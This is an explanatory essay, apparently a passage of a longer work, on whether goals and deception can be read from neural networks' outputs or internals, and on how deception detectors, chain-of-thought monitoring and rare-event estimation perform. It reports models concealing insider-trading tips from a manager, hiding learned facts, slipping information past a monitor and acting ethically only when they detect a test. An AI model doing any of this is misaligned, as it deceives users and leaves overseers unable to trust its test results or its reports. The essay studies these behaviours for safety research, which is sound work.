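Nobody could build Block's lookup table, because it would need far more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Block answered that his machine only has to be conceivable. That is enough to refute a definition of intelligence in terms of outputs, but outputs are still good evidence of intelligence. A system that fits in the real world has to produce its answers by a more compact method, though its outputs don't reveal which one.

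Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, can accept Block's conclusion. For them, wanting to reach the exit is a state that combines with beliefs about the maze to produce a choice of path. If the belief that a door is open changes, the same want leads to a different route. The table has no state with this role, since each of its entries is independent of the others. Block's machine is therefore an argument against behaviourism, which defines mental states by behaviour alone, but not against functionalism in general.

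If functionalists are right, a network's goals belong to the algorithmic level. A replacement network would then have the same goals if it had the same kinds of states interacting in the same way, even if different units carried them.

An example from Armstrong and Mindermann seems to support this view. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only an unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is acting very confident. She stays in. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has concluded from his confidence that he will. Reading the program that Alice runs would show which goal she has, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour.

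However, the two versions of Alice don't compute the same function over all inputs. If Bob looked nervous, the Alice who wants money would still stay in, and the one who wants to flatter him would fold. An observer who looks inside the program can tell them apart without waiting for such a hand, but only by knowing what the program's parts represent. Armstrong and Mindermann gave their variables descriptive names, which a trained network doesn't have.

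### Looking for goals and plans inside networks

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness from activations. They reasoned that an agent needs foresight to earn rare rewards, so training on sparse rewards should produce more goal-directed networks. For language models, they trained copies of Llama-2-7B on maths problems, penalising some copies for every token and others for only one random token in each text. A classifier learned to separate the two kinds of copy by their activations, and it still worked when the copies had been trained on a different set of maths problems.

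The classifier probably did not detect goals. The expected penalty on a random token equals the average penalty over all tokens, so both objectives have the same ideal function. The copies differed in how much training signal they received from each text, and the classifier could have detected that difference instead.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, moved through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares to reach a goal. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

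Some of the model's behaviour suggested that it was also attracted to keys. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key. In a version without a door, where the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

A model that takes a wrong step may still be pursuing the goal but be mistaken about where things are. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions. They then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

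Some of the model's mistakes would be correct moves on an inaccurate map just by chance. In a maze, usually only one of the four moves is best, so a map unrelated to the model's beliefs would make about a quarter of its mistakes correct. On the most maze-like grids, the reconstructed map made 37.4% of them correct, which is not far above that. Grids with few walls often have two best moves, so chance could account for about half, but there the reconstructed map made 88.4% correct. The map therefore seems to capture some of the model's beliefs. It is still a rough guide, because the model's steps were right more often on the real grid (about 87%) than on the reconstructed one (82.5%).

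Arghal and colleagues also did not establish that the model uses the information the probe decodes. They replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different position. This changed the model's choice of step only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain tokens. Replacing activations in one layer at the positions where the probe worked had no effect.

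*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Bush and colleagues, provides the causal evidence that the grid study lacks. It examines a recurrent network that learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network's designers gave it no model of the game to use for looking ahead.

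Bush and colleagues used probes to find concepts that would be useful for planning, and watched the network build plans from them before it moved. When they altered these plans inside the network, its behaviour changed to match. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later traced how the weights and activations of the same type of network carry out the planning.

Block's argument is about this kind of difference. A table of Sokoban moves could have the same outputs as this network, but it would contain no plan to alter. Researchers can use the network's internal plan to predict how the network will behave after they change that plan, which they could not do from its full function alone.

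Looking inside a network doesn't by itself settle whether its goal is R or −R. Suppose a network assigns a number to each plan and carries out the plan with the highest number. If an engineer reversed the sign of these numbers and made the network pick the lowest, it would do the same thing by practically the same steps. We could describe either version as wanting what it plans for or as pursuing what it hates. The natural assumption is that the goal is whatever the selection favours. This assumption is still normative, but internal evidence shows us the selection process it applies to.

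### Whether goals can be measured objectively

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that neither behaviour nor internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness, partly because goals can be specified in ever finer detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. Experiments can distinguish many of these goals, as they can the two goals in CoinRun. Swapping the cheese for bread, for example, would separate some of them. But the list of candidates is endless, so an experimenter always has to decide which ones to compare.

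Another objection is that measures such as MEG treat the rest of the world as fixed. If two mice compete for cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity can be objective even if it is too hard to compute.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against internal measures of a network's goals because different networks can pursue the same goal in very different ways, so there may be no common sign of it to find. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than guessing.

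This experiment shows only that one method of reading weights failed, which is less than the paper claims. The probe received raw weights, and many arrangements of weights can carry out the same computation. The probe was also unnecessary, because running each network on examples from both tasks would very likely have revealed which task it had learned. The Sokoban study succeeded by examining activations and changing them.

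The suggestion that a system can pursue a goal without representing it has better support. In a study of mice, brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task rather than the goal itself. A search for a "goal feature" in a network might fail for the same reason, even if the network's behaviour is strongly goal-directed.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, and isn't a property of the system alone. They are right, but that doesn't make the score a matter of opinion. A train's speed is different for someone on the platform and someone in the next carriage, yet everyone can agree on both figures. Likewise, once researchers have fixed the environment and the candidate goals, anyone who calculates MEG should get the same answer. The analogy doesn't extend to the choice of candidates, because no rule converts a mouse's score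 for pursuing cheese into its score for pursuing food the way physics converts one observer's speeds into another's. In practice, the question researchers are asking often determines the candidates. Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would follow its grader or its developers, and that question has an answer even if nobody can list every other goal the model might have.

Their last argument applies to both internal and behavioural measures. If a mouse has learned to look for yellow things in a world where the only yellow things are pieces of cheese, we would probably say that it is looking for cheese. An identical mouse in a world where the only yellow things are flowers would respond to the same sights with the same movements and brain activity, but we would say that it is looking for flowers. If these descriptions are right, what an animal or a network is looking for depends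 partly on its surroundings.

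## Whether deception is settled by the function a network computes

A network that gives a false answer may be wrong without being deceptive. Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), and many add that the deceiver must not share the belief. A teacher who passes on an outdated fact in good faith does not deceive the class.

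Lying differs slightly from deception, and researchers who build lie detectors for language models commonly define it as stating something one believes to be false. An actor can do this on stage without deceiving anyone, and a politician can deceive people using only true statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that no definition of lying is universally accepted.

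If deception requires an intention, looking for it in a network raises the same difficulties as looking for goals. Some researchers avoid these difficulties by defining deception without reference to intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts any behaviour that gives people false beliefs and so benefits the system, whatever happens inside it. Under that definition, a network's full function largely settles whether it deceives a given listener. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by contrast, requires the deceiver to keep an accurate representation of the truth while misleading someone, which sounds like a claim about internals. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of the 18 papers in their review of deceptive game algorithms gave no formal definition of deception.

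### Belief and intention as patterns of choice

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it in three parts:

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement is false.
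- An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were certain to happen anyway, the agent would be willing to switch.
- Agent S deceives agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S does not believe it.

They apply this to a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own type and either defends or retreats. An opponent sees this move, but not the type, and decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets two points if the opponent doesn't attack, and one more for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

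The signaller does best by always defending, and the opponent by attacking only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller's points are:

| Weak signaller's move | If the opponent attacks anyone who retreats | If the opponent never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

A weak signaller therefore defends, but it would retreat if it were safe from attack anyway, so it defends with the intention of preventing the attack. The opponent acts as though the signaller were strong, and would attack if it knew the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller doesn't believe this itself, because it defends whether it is strong or weak.

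The last step also implies, oddly, that the signaller doesn't believe that it is weak either, although it has observed its type. Under the definition, an agent counts as having information only if that information affects its choices, so an agent can meet the definition without the accurate private representation that *Lessons from a Chimp* requires.

Sahbane and colleagues say that these definitions refer only to behaviour, but that behaviour includes what an agent would do if the rules were different. A network's full function covers those cases only if the network can receive the changed rules as input. A language model can be told in its prompt that an attack is impossible, and its response is part of its full function. A small network trained on a single game may have no input for the rules, so finding out how it would adapt means training it again, which tests more than its full function.

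### Two models and a swimming pool

Suppose two language models answer questions for a travel company. A customer asks whether a hotel's outdoor pool is open in March, and both models say yes, but the hotel drains the pool every winter. The first model's training data didn't include this fact. The second model learned this fact in training and conceals it to win the booking.

Their answers to this question are identical, but we would expect their functions to differ elsewhere:

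| Input | Model that lacks the information | Model that conceals it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks about the pool | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The same question, but the company gains nothing from a booking | "Yes" | "No" |
| The same question from the manager who drains the pool | "Yes" | "No" |
| A request to plan a family's three days at the hotel in March | Includes swimming | Leaves out swimming |

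No single row is conclusive. A cautious deceiver might give the manager the same false answer, and an ignorant model might leave out swimming because March is cold. A consistent pattern across many such inputs would be much harder to explain as ignorance.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested whether a model's preference for concealment depends on what the listener knows. An AI trader called Alpha buys shares after a secret tip about a merger, and its manager, Amy, asks whether it had non-public information. Some prompts stated that Amy knew nothing beyond Alpha's report, and others that she had already heard about the tip. The preference for concealing the tip was higher when Amy didn't know about it, by 33 percentage points in Gemma 4 26B and 13 in Qwen 3.6 27B. A blanket habit of denial would not produce this difference. But its size depended heavily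 on how the question was framed. With positive framing it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, and with negative framing it was only 8 and 1.

Shkolnikov's results on incentives are less clear. Telling Alpha to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the gains, which we wouldn't expect from a model pursuing returns. However, checks on whether the models had taken in the payoffs fell below the study's standard. The late version of OpenAI's o3 is a better example of sensitivity to incentives, because it usually kept its promise only when it believed its grader rewarded honesty.

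The best example of tasks that use a concealed fact comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. The model denied knowing when asked directly, but when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. On new tasks where gender was relevant, such models used the gender they had learned 78% of the time when based on Qwen 3.6 27B and 60% of the time when based on Qwen 3.5 27B.

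All these comparisons should use the models' probabilities or many sampled answers, because a language model usually picks each token at random according to its probability. Shkolnikov found that this sampling sometimes produced a false answer even when the model gave the true one a higher probability.

### If no input separates them

Now suppose the second travel model gives the same outputs as the first on every possible input. Even the manager gets the answer that the pool is open, and every family visiting in March gets a plan that includes swimming. Internally, the model still retrieves a record that the pool is empty, but a later step always reverses that record before the output.

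By Ward and colleagues' definition, this model doesn't deceive anyone about the pool. It acts as though the pool were open, and no incentive described in a prompt would change its answer.

Philosophers disagree about whether a network believes what it says. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders theories of belief by how much they require of a system's internal structure. Dispositionalists require the least, because they define belief by what a system tends to do in various circumstances. Representationalists, at the other end, require an internal state with the right content.

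Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a functional view of belief based on Dennett's intentional stance. Assuming that both models believe the pool is open predicts their behavior perfectly, so a functionalist of this kind can say that both are mistaken and one has strange wiring. Smith and colleagues allow that an explicit representation might be enough for belief, though they don't think it is necessary. Other functionalists define a belief by its role among a system's internal states. On their view, the hidden record has much of the role of a belief if it changes when the model reads about the pool and the model draws conclusions from it before reversing it.

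A defender of internal representation can say that the second model believes the pool is empty and is lying, but this requires the hidden record to count as a belief, and not every record does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The hidden record is accurate, but it is doubtful that it meets the use criterion, since it contributes to an answer only by being reversed.

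Even if the record is a belief, the model may not be deceiving anyone. Faulty training could have produced the reversing step for reasons unrelated to bookings or to what customers think. Someone arguing for deception from internal evidence would also have to find something that selects the false answer because it misleads.

The full function therefore settles whether customers receive false information, and whether this varies with the listener and the incentives described in the prompt. It doesn't settle whether the network contains an accurate record. This matters if someone changes the network, because removing the reversing step would make the second model truthful, while the first model has no accurate record it could output.

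### Why deception detectors are hard to evaluate

A deception detector is a method for telling when an AI system is deceiving someone, ideally before anyone has caught it. Testing one requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody has enough such examples.

They explain the problem with a triad of beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two, we can often infer the third. If we know a dog wants food and we see it run to the kitchen, we can infer that it believes there is food there. With a language model, we are unsure about both its desires and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two would explain the same action.

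Even a chatbot's actions are hard to use as evidence of what it believes. A man who says he has no money and then buys a car reveals that he lied. But when a chatbot makes a claim in one conversation and denies it in another, we have only two contradictory statements, and it isn't obvious which one reflects its belief.

Smith and colleagues also distinguish between levels of deception. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog with no idea of what its owner believes may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs to affect an opponent's beliefs. Smith and colleagues want detectors for this last kind, which they call strategic deception.

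It is often unclear which level a model has reached. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to get information about nationality past the monitor, or it may have learned to do this automatically, without representing the monitor at all.

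Role-play also makes deception hard to identify. A prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. If the model thinks it is writing a story for a researcher, it may not be trying to deceive anyone.

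A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini's system prompt stated that the model was Qwen, which another company makes, Gemini usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after the user told it to stop role-playing. When the prompt instructed it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the same request made it identify itself as Gemini again. Researchers who label "I am Qwen" a lie because Gemini gives a different answer elsewhere may be mislabelling a sincere mistake.

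Sometimes there is no hidden fact for the model to lie about. Shkolnikov showed models ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run contains the same text up to this point, so the model is in the same internal state each time and can't have made a different secret choice in each run. When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, the models' answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt had specified the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. A model that changes its answer when the prompt hasn't specified a choice therefore isn't lying about an earlier one.

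Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems:

| Proposal | Problem that remains |
|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intention | Researchers still have to establish the belief, and role-play still complicates this |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Any deception that it doesn't write down gets the label "honest" |
| Train a known belief into a model | The model may not really adopt the belief, and may learn to hide it as a reflex |
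| Study deception that arises in realistic tasks | The behaviour has more possible explanations |
| Train detectors on simple deception and hope that they generalise | Nobody can check this without clear examples of strategic deception |

They are more hopeful about combining some of these with better controls, such as checking whether a model finds a scenario plausible and whether its beliefs persist when the context changes. Agents that use tools may help too, because their actions can contradict their statements. Another proposal is to have models play a game that rewards lying, such as Werewolf, and give a lie detector to only one of two equally good players. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time, so researchers can test the detector without labeling any lies.

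The French translation test follows another of their suggestions, to use beliefs that affect more than what a model asserts. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the test is limited because proving that a model holds a belief it denies is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases from lies they already know how to detect in some setting.

### What probes have achieved

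Most recent detectors are linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of a network's activations. The best-known design comes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

1. Tell the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and insert the start of a factual statement as its reply, such as "The blue whale is the".
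2. Insert the same words after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person.
3. Train a probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model received.

The words are identical and stop before the statement becomes true or false, so the probe can't succeed by checking facts.

Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random deceptive response as more deceptive than a random honest one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored above 0.96 on tests of behaviours such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming. They also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to give a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set this threshold differently from how the paper described. After they corrected it, the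 probe caught 73.2%. Other researchers found that the probe raised false alarms on fiction and harmless role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. On ten sets of deceptive and honest responses, the original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each set raised the average to 0.797, although this choice used the test results.

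Probes trained on part of a test set and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contain information that separates the deceptive responses from the honest ones, but a signal that works on one set often fails on another.

Tests on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, gave similar results. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four of its sets using Mistral Small 3.1. In these sets, the model pretends to have a certain identity, denies knowing the user's gender, picks a wrong answer to a dangerous question, or denies knowing how to do something hazardous. A standard probe trained on other lies had an average AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while probes trained within each set averaged 0.93. On denials of hazardous knowledge, the standard probe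 scored below 0.15, which means it usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than lies. More complicated probes did little better.

Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lies with lies they had trained into 13 models. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers recognized as honest. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
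|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of its answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The detectors fail partly because their thresholds between honest and deceptive responses are badly placed. The first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it often ranked responses correctly even though its threshold was almost useless.

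The "Did you lie?" probe also performed differently on two versions of the gender secret. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 when a prompt told the model to keep the secret, but it did much worse when the model had been trained to behave similarly. Its readings therefore depend on more than the model's behaviour. This is an advantage if the probe detects something that outputs can't show, but it also means that the probe's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another that behaves the same way.

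### Deception or a correlate?

The training labels for these probes come from instructions or from behaviour. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design, "deceptive" means the prompt asked for a deceptive character. In Liars' Bench, it often means the model contradicted an answer it gave in another context. A probe can match such labels by detecting anything that usually accompanies them. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but it may have done so by recognising the form of the prompt.

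von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for correlates of this kind. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered questions both as ordinary assistants and in the role of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Since the false answers all followed a character prompt, a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. They therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt.

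Another test separated truth from following instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The two possible replies were "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. A low score means the probe tended to rate the false answers as more truthful.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
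|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' honest and deceptive instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The new probe's training examples included questions where the instructions demanded a wrong answer, so its perfect score in the last column is expected. Its success with the characters is better evidence, because it was not trained on them. But other correlates probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two others, but only 0.17 when the answers followed the same character prompt.

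Even the new probe doesn't necessarily detect deception. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. By this definition, a model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request is lying, even though the user knows it is performing. The probe's success shows that activations during the performance can be used to predict the model's ordinary answer, which is a fact about its outputs in another context. Finding an intention to mislead would take different evidence. For example, researchers could look for a representation of the listener's beliefs and test whether altering it changes the model's answer.

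A correlate of deception can still be useful. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will help auditors decide where to look, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "this model almost certainly doesn't believe it has a harmful goal". A detector that responds to general misbehaviour could fulfil the weak hope, but the results so far fall well short of what the strong hope would require.

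### Where written reasoning belongs

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is output, so two networks with the same full function write the same reasoning with the same probability. The text can also be part of the algorithm, because the model reads it when producing each new token. It can therefore hold intermediate results, like pencil marks in long addition.

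If the second travel model wrote, "The pool is empty in March, but saying so would lose the booking", this would be much better evidence of deception than its final "yes". Smith and colleagues accept labels based on such explicit statements for 2025 models, which struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing down a plan. But a model that writes down no plan may still be deceptive, and a detector validated only against these labels might recognise only deception that appears in writing.

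Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several reasons why it might not be. A model may write a justification for an answer it has already settled on, or the text may help its computation without describing it. The models in Shkolnikov's guessing game did the first, giving reasons for whichever option random sampling had picked.

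Cooney and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the reasoning and answers of the models they had trained to lie and judge whether those models were lying. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, far higher than any probe's. But GPT-5.5 Pro had an advantage because it could read the reasoning, and the researchers had discarded the trained models' responses if the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The trained models might also have learned to write about a belief without using it, so the French translations matter as separate evidence.

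Reading a model's written reasoning can expose misconduct even if the text doesn't fully describe the computation. A model might misdescribe its arithmetic and still mention that it is hiding something. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an overseer can spot misbehaviour from the text. Model size may matter too, since *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more.

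According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report such tests in its frontier safety reports. Outside researchers have tested 18 frontier models, which suggests that a common comparison is feasible.

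Researchers need to check that written reasoning affects the answer in the right way before they treat it as a report of the algorithm. For example, they could change "the pool is empty" to "the pool is open" partway through the text and see whether the rest of the reasoning and the answer change to match. If both change, the written step probably contributes to the answer, but the model may also do other computation in its activations that never appears in the text.

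## What internal evidence shows about behaviour no test has reached

A network's full function determines whether any input would make it explain how to build a bomb. Asking this question doesn't require a theory of belief or intention. But developers can test only a small fraction of possible inputs, so they have to judge how the network would behave on the rest by other means.

### How much clean tests rule out

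Suppose a developer draws n inputs at random from those that a network will receive in use, and the network handles all of them safely. If it fails on a fraction p of such inputs, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

If a network's failure rate is p, the chance that n tests find no failures falls to 5% when np is about 3. So by the rule of three, after n clean tests we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n.

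After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, which allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The network may be much safer than that, but the tests can't show it. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. That assumption fails if people start using the network for something new, if an attacker searches for the one phrase that makes it misbehave, or if the network can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in them.

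Anthropic ran into this last problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%. If the 0% had come from 1,000 tests, the rule of three would have put the rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The 8% is also approximate, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem and may have had side effects.

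### Looking inside to predict outputs

The travel model's internals mattered because its hidden record of the empty pool might be part of what makes a model deceptive. Internals can also be evidence about outputs that nobody has seen. The cash register that goes back to zero after £99.99 has no beliefs, but anyone who opens it and finds room for only four digits can predict what will happen at £100. This gives even a shopkeeper who cares only about correct bills a reason to look inside.

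Such predictions can be wrong. The register might have a fifth digit in a separate compartment that engages only at £100, and someone who had explained how it produced every bill so far could easily have missed this part. A related problem arises when a network has several equally good circuit explanations that predict different outputs for an untried input. A researcher can't tell from their success on tested inputs which one to trust.

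### Estimating rare behaviour from the weights

*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a programme for estimating how often a network will behave in a certain way, without having to observe that behaviour. ARC imagines a detector that labels each of the network's outputs as catastrophic or not, and aims to calculate the probability of a catastrophic label for a given distribution of inputs.

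Suppose that examining the detector reveals that it gives this label only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the network shows that the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Estimating it by sampling outputs would take about 10^18 samples, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. The second method works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

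ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. For every architecture, there should be an estimation method that does at least as well as sampling if it receives the weights and an explanation of the network's structure. In about the time it takes to run the network on 1/ε² inputs, the method should achieve

squared error ≤ ε² · (variance of the output),

which is the error to expect from averaging 1/ε² random outputs. The length of the explanation can grow only in proportion to the number of weights. The explanation could still cheat by simply stating the answer, so ARC requires the method to do well on average over many questions about the same network.

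The method must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it means that the method cannot rely on untested behaviour resembling tested behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, we estimate its average output as zero from a simple argument about its structure, and 100 tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would count those 100 inputs, keep the estimate of zero for the other million or so, and give 100/2^20, or about 0.0001. It could give 1 only if it included an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. This requirement is meant to guard against parts like the hidden compartment in the cash register.

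ARC believes the principle because large discrepancies need causes. If a simple argument predicts an average of 0.50 but the true average is 0.49, and chance can't explain the gap, then something in the network's structure must, and an explanation can point to that structure. This bold conjecture implies, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

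A method that only matched sampling would be of little use for rare events, but ARC expects that a method that matches sampling even in the worst cases would do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. A stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic method always beats sampling by at least a logarithmic factor, is false. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report methods that achieve this speed-up on several problems, but also a counterexample to the general conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model found. The original principle is still open.

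### Results on random networks

The best results so far concern multilayer perceptrons with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the distribution of the inputs and work out how each layer transforms it.

For a single unit, a short calculation gives the average output without running any inputs through it. Suppose a unit has weights 3 and 4 and receives two independent inputs, each from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The unit outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its average output is 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99.

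The next layer is harder because its inputs are neither normal nor independent. The method therefore tracks cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution: first-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as n grows.

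With 256 units per layer and the same amount of computing, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of rare events in which a value inside the network exceeds a threshold. If the true probability p is small, estimating it from N samples gives a mean squared error of about p/N. Always answering "zero" gives a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. Their method used about as much computing as 5,695 samples, so sampling with the same computing would have been worse than answering "zero" for any probability below 1 in 5,695. The method's typical error was still under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around two in a million. If an event never occurred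 in 5,695 tests, that would show only that its rate was below about one in 1,900.

The rule of three, however, holds for every network if the tests are representative. Wu and colleagues report errors averaged over networks with random weights, and the estimate for a particular network could be much worse.

### What is missing for trained networks

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks, which do nothing useful, to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step is to handle the structure that training adds. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method, possibly because the estimates are guaranteed only for random weights.

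Structure is hard to describe even in tiny trained networks. ARC has been studying a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. The largest one its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, according to *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026). They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed.

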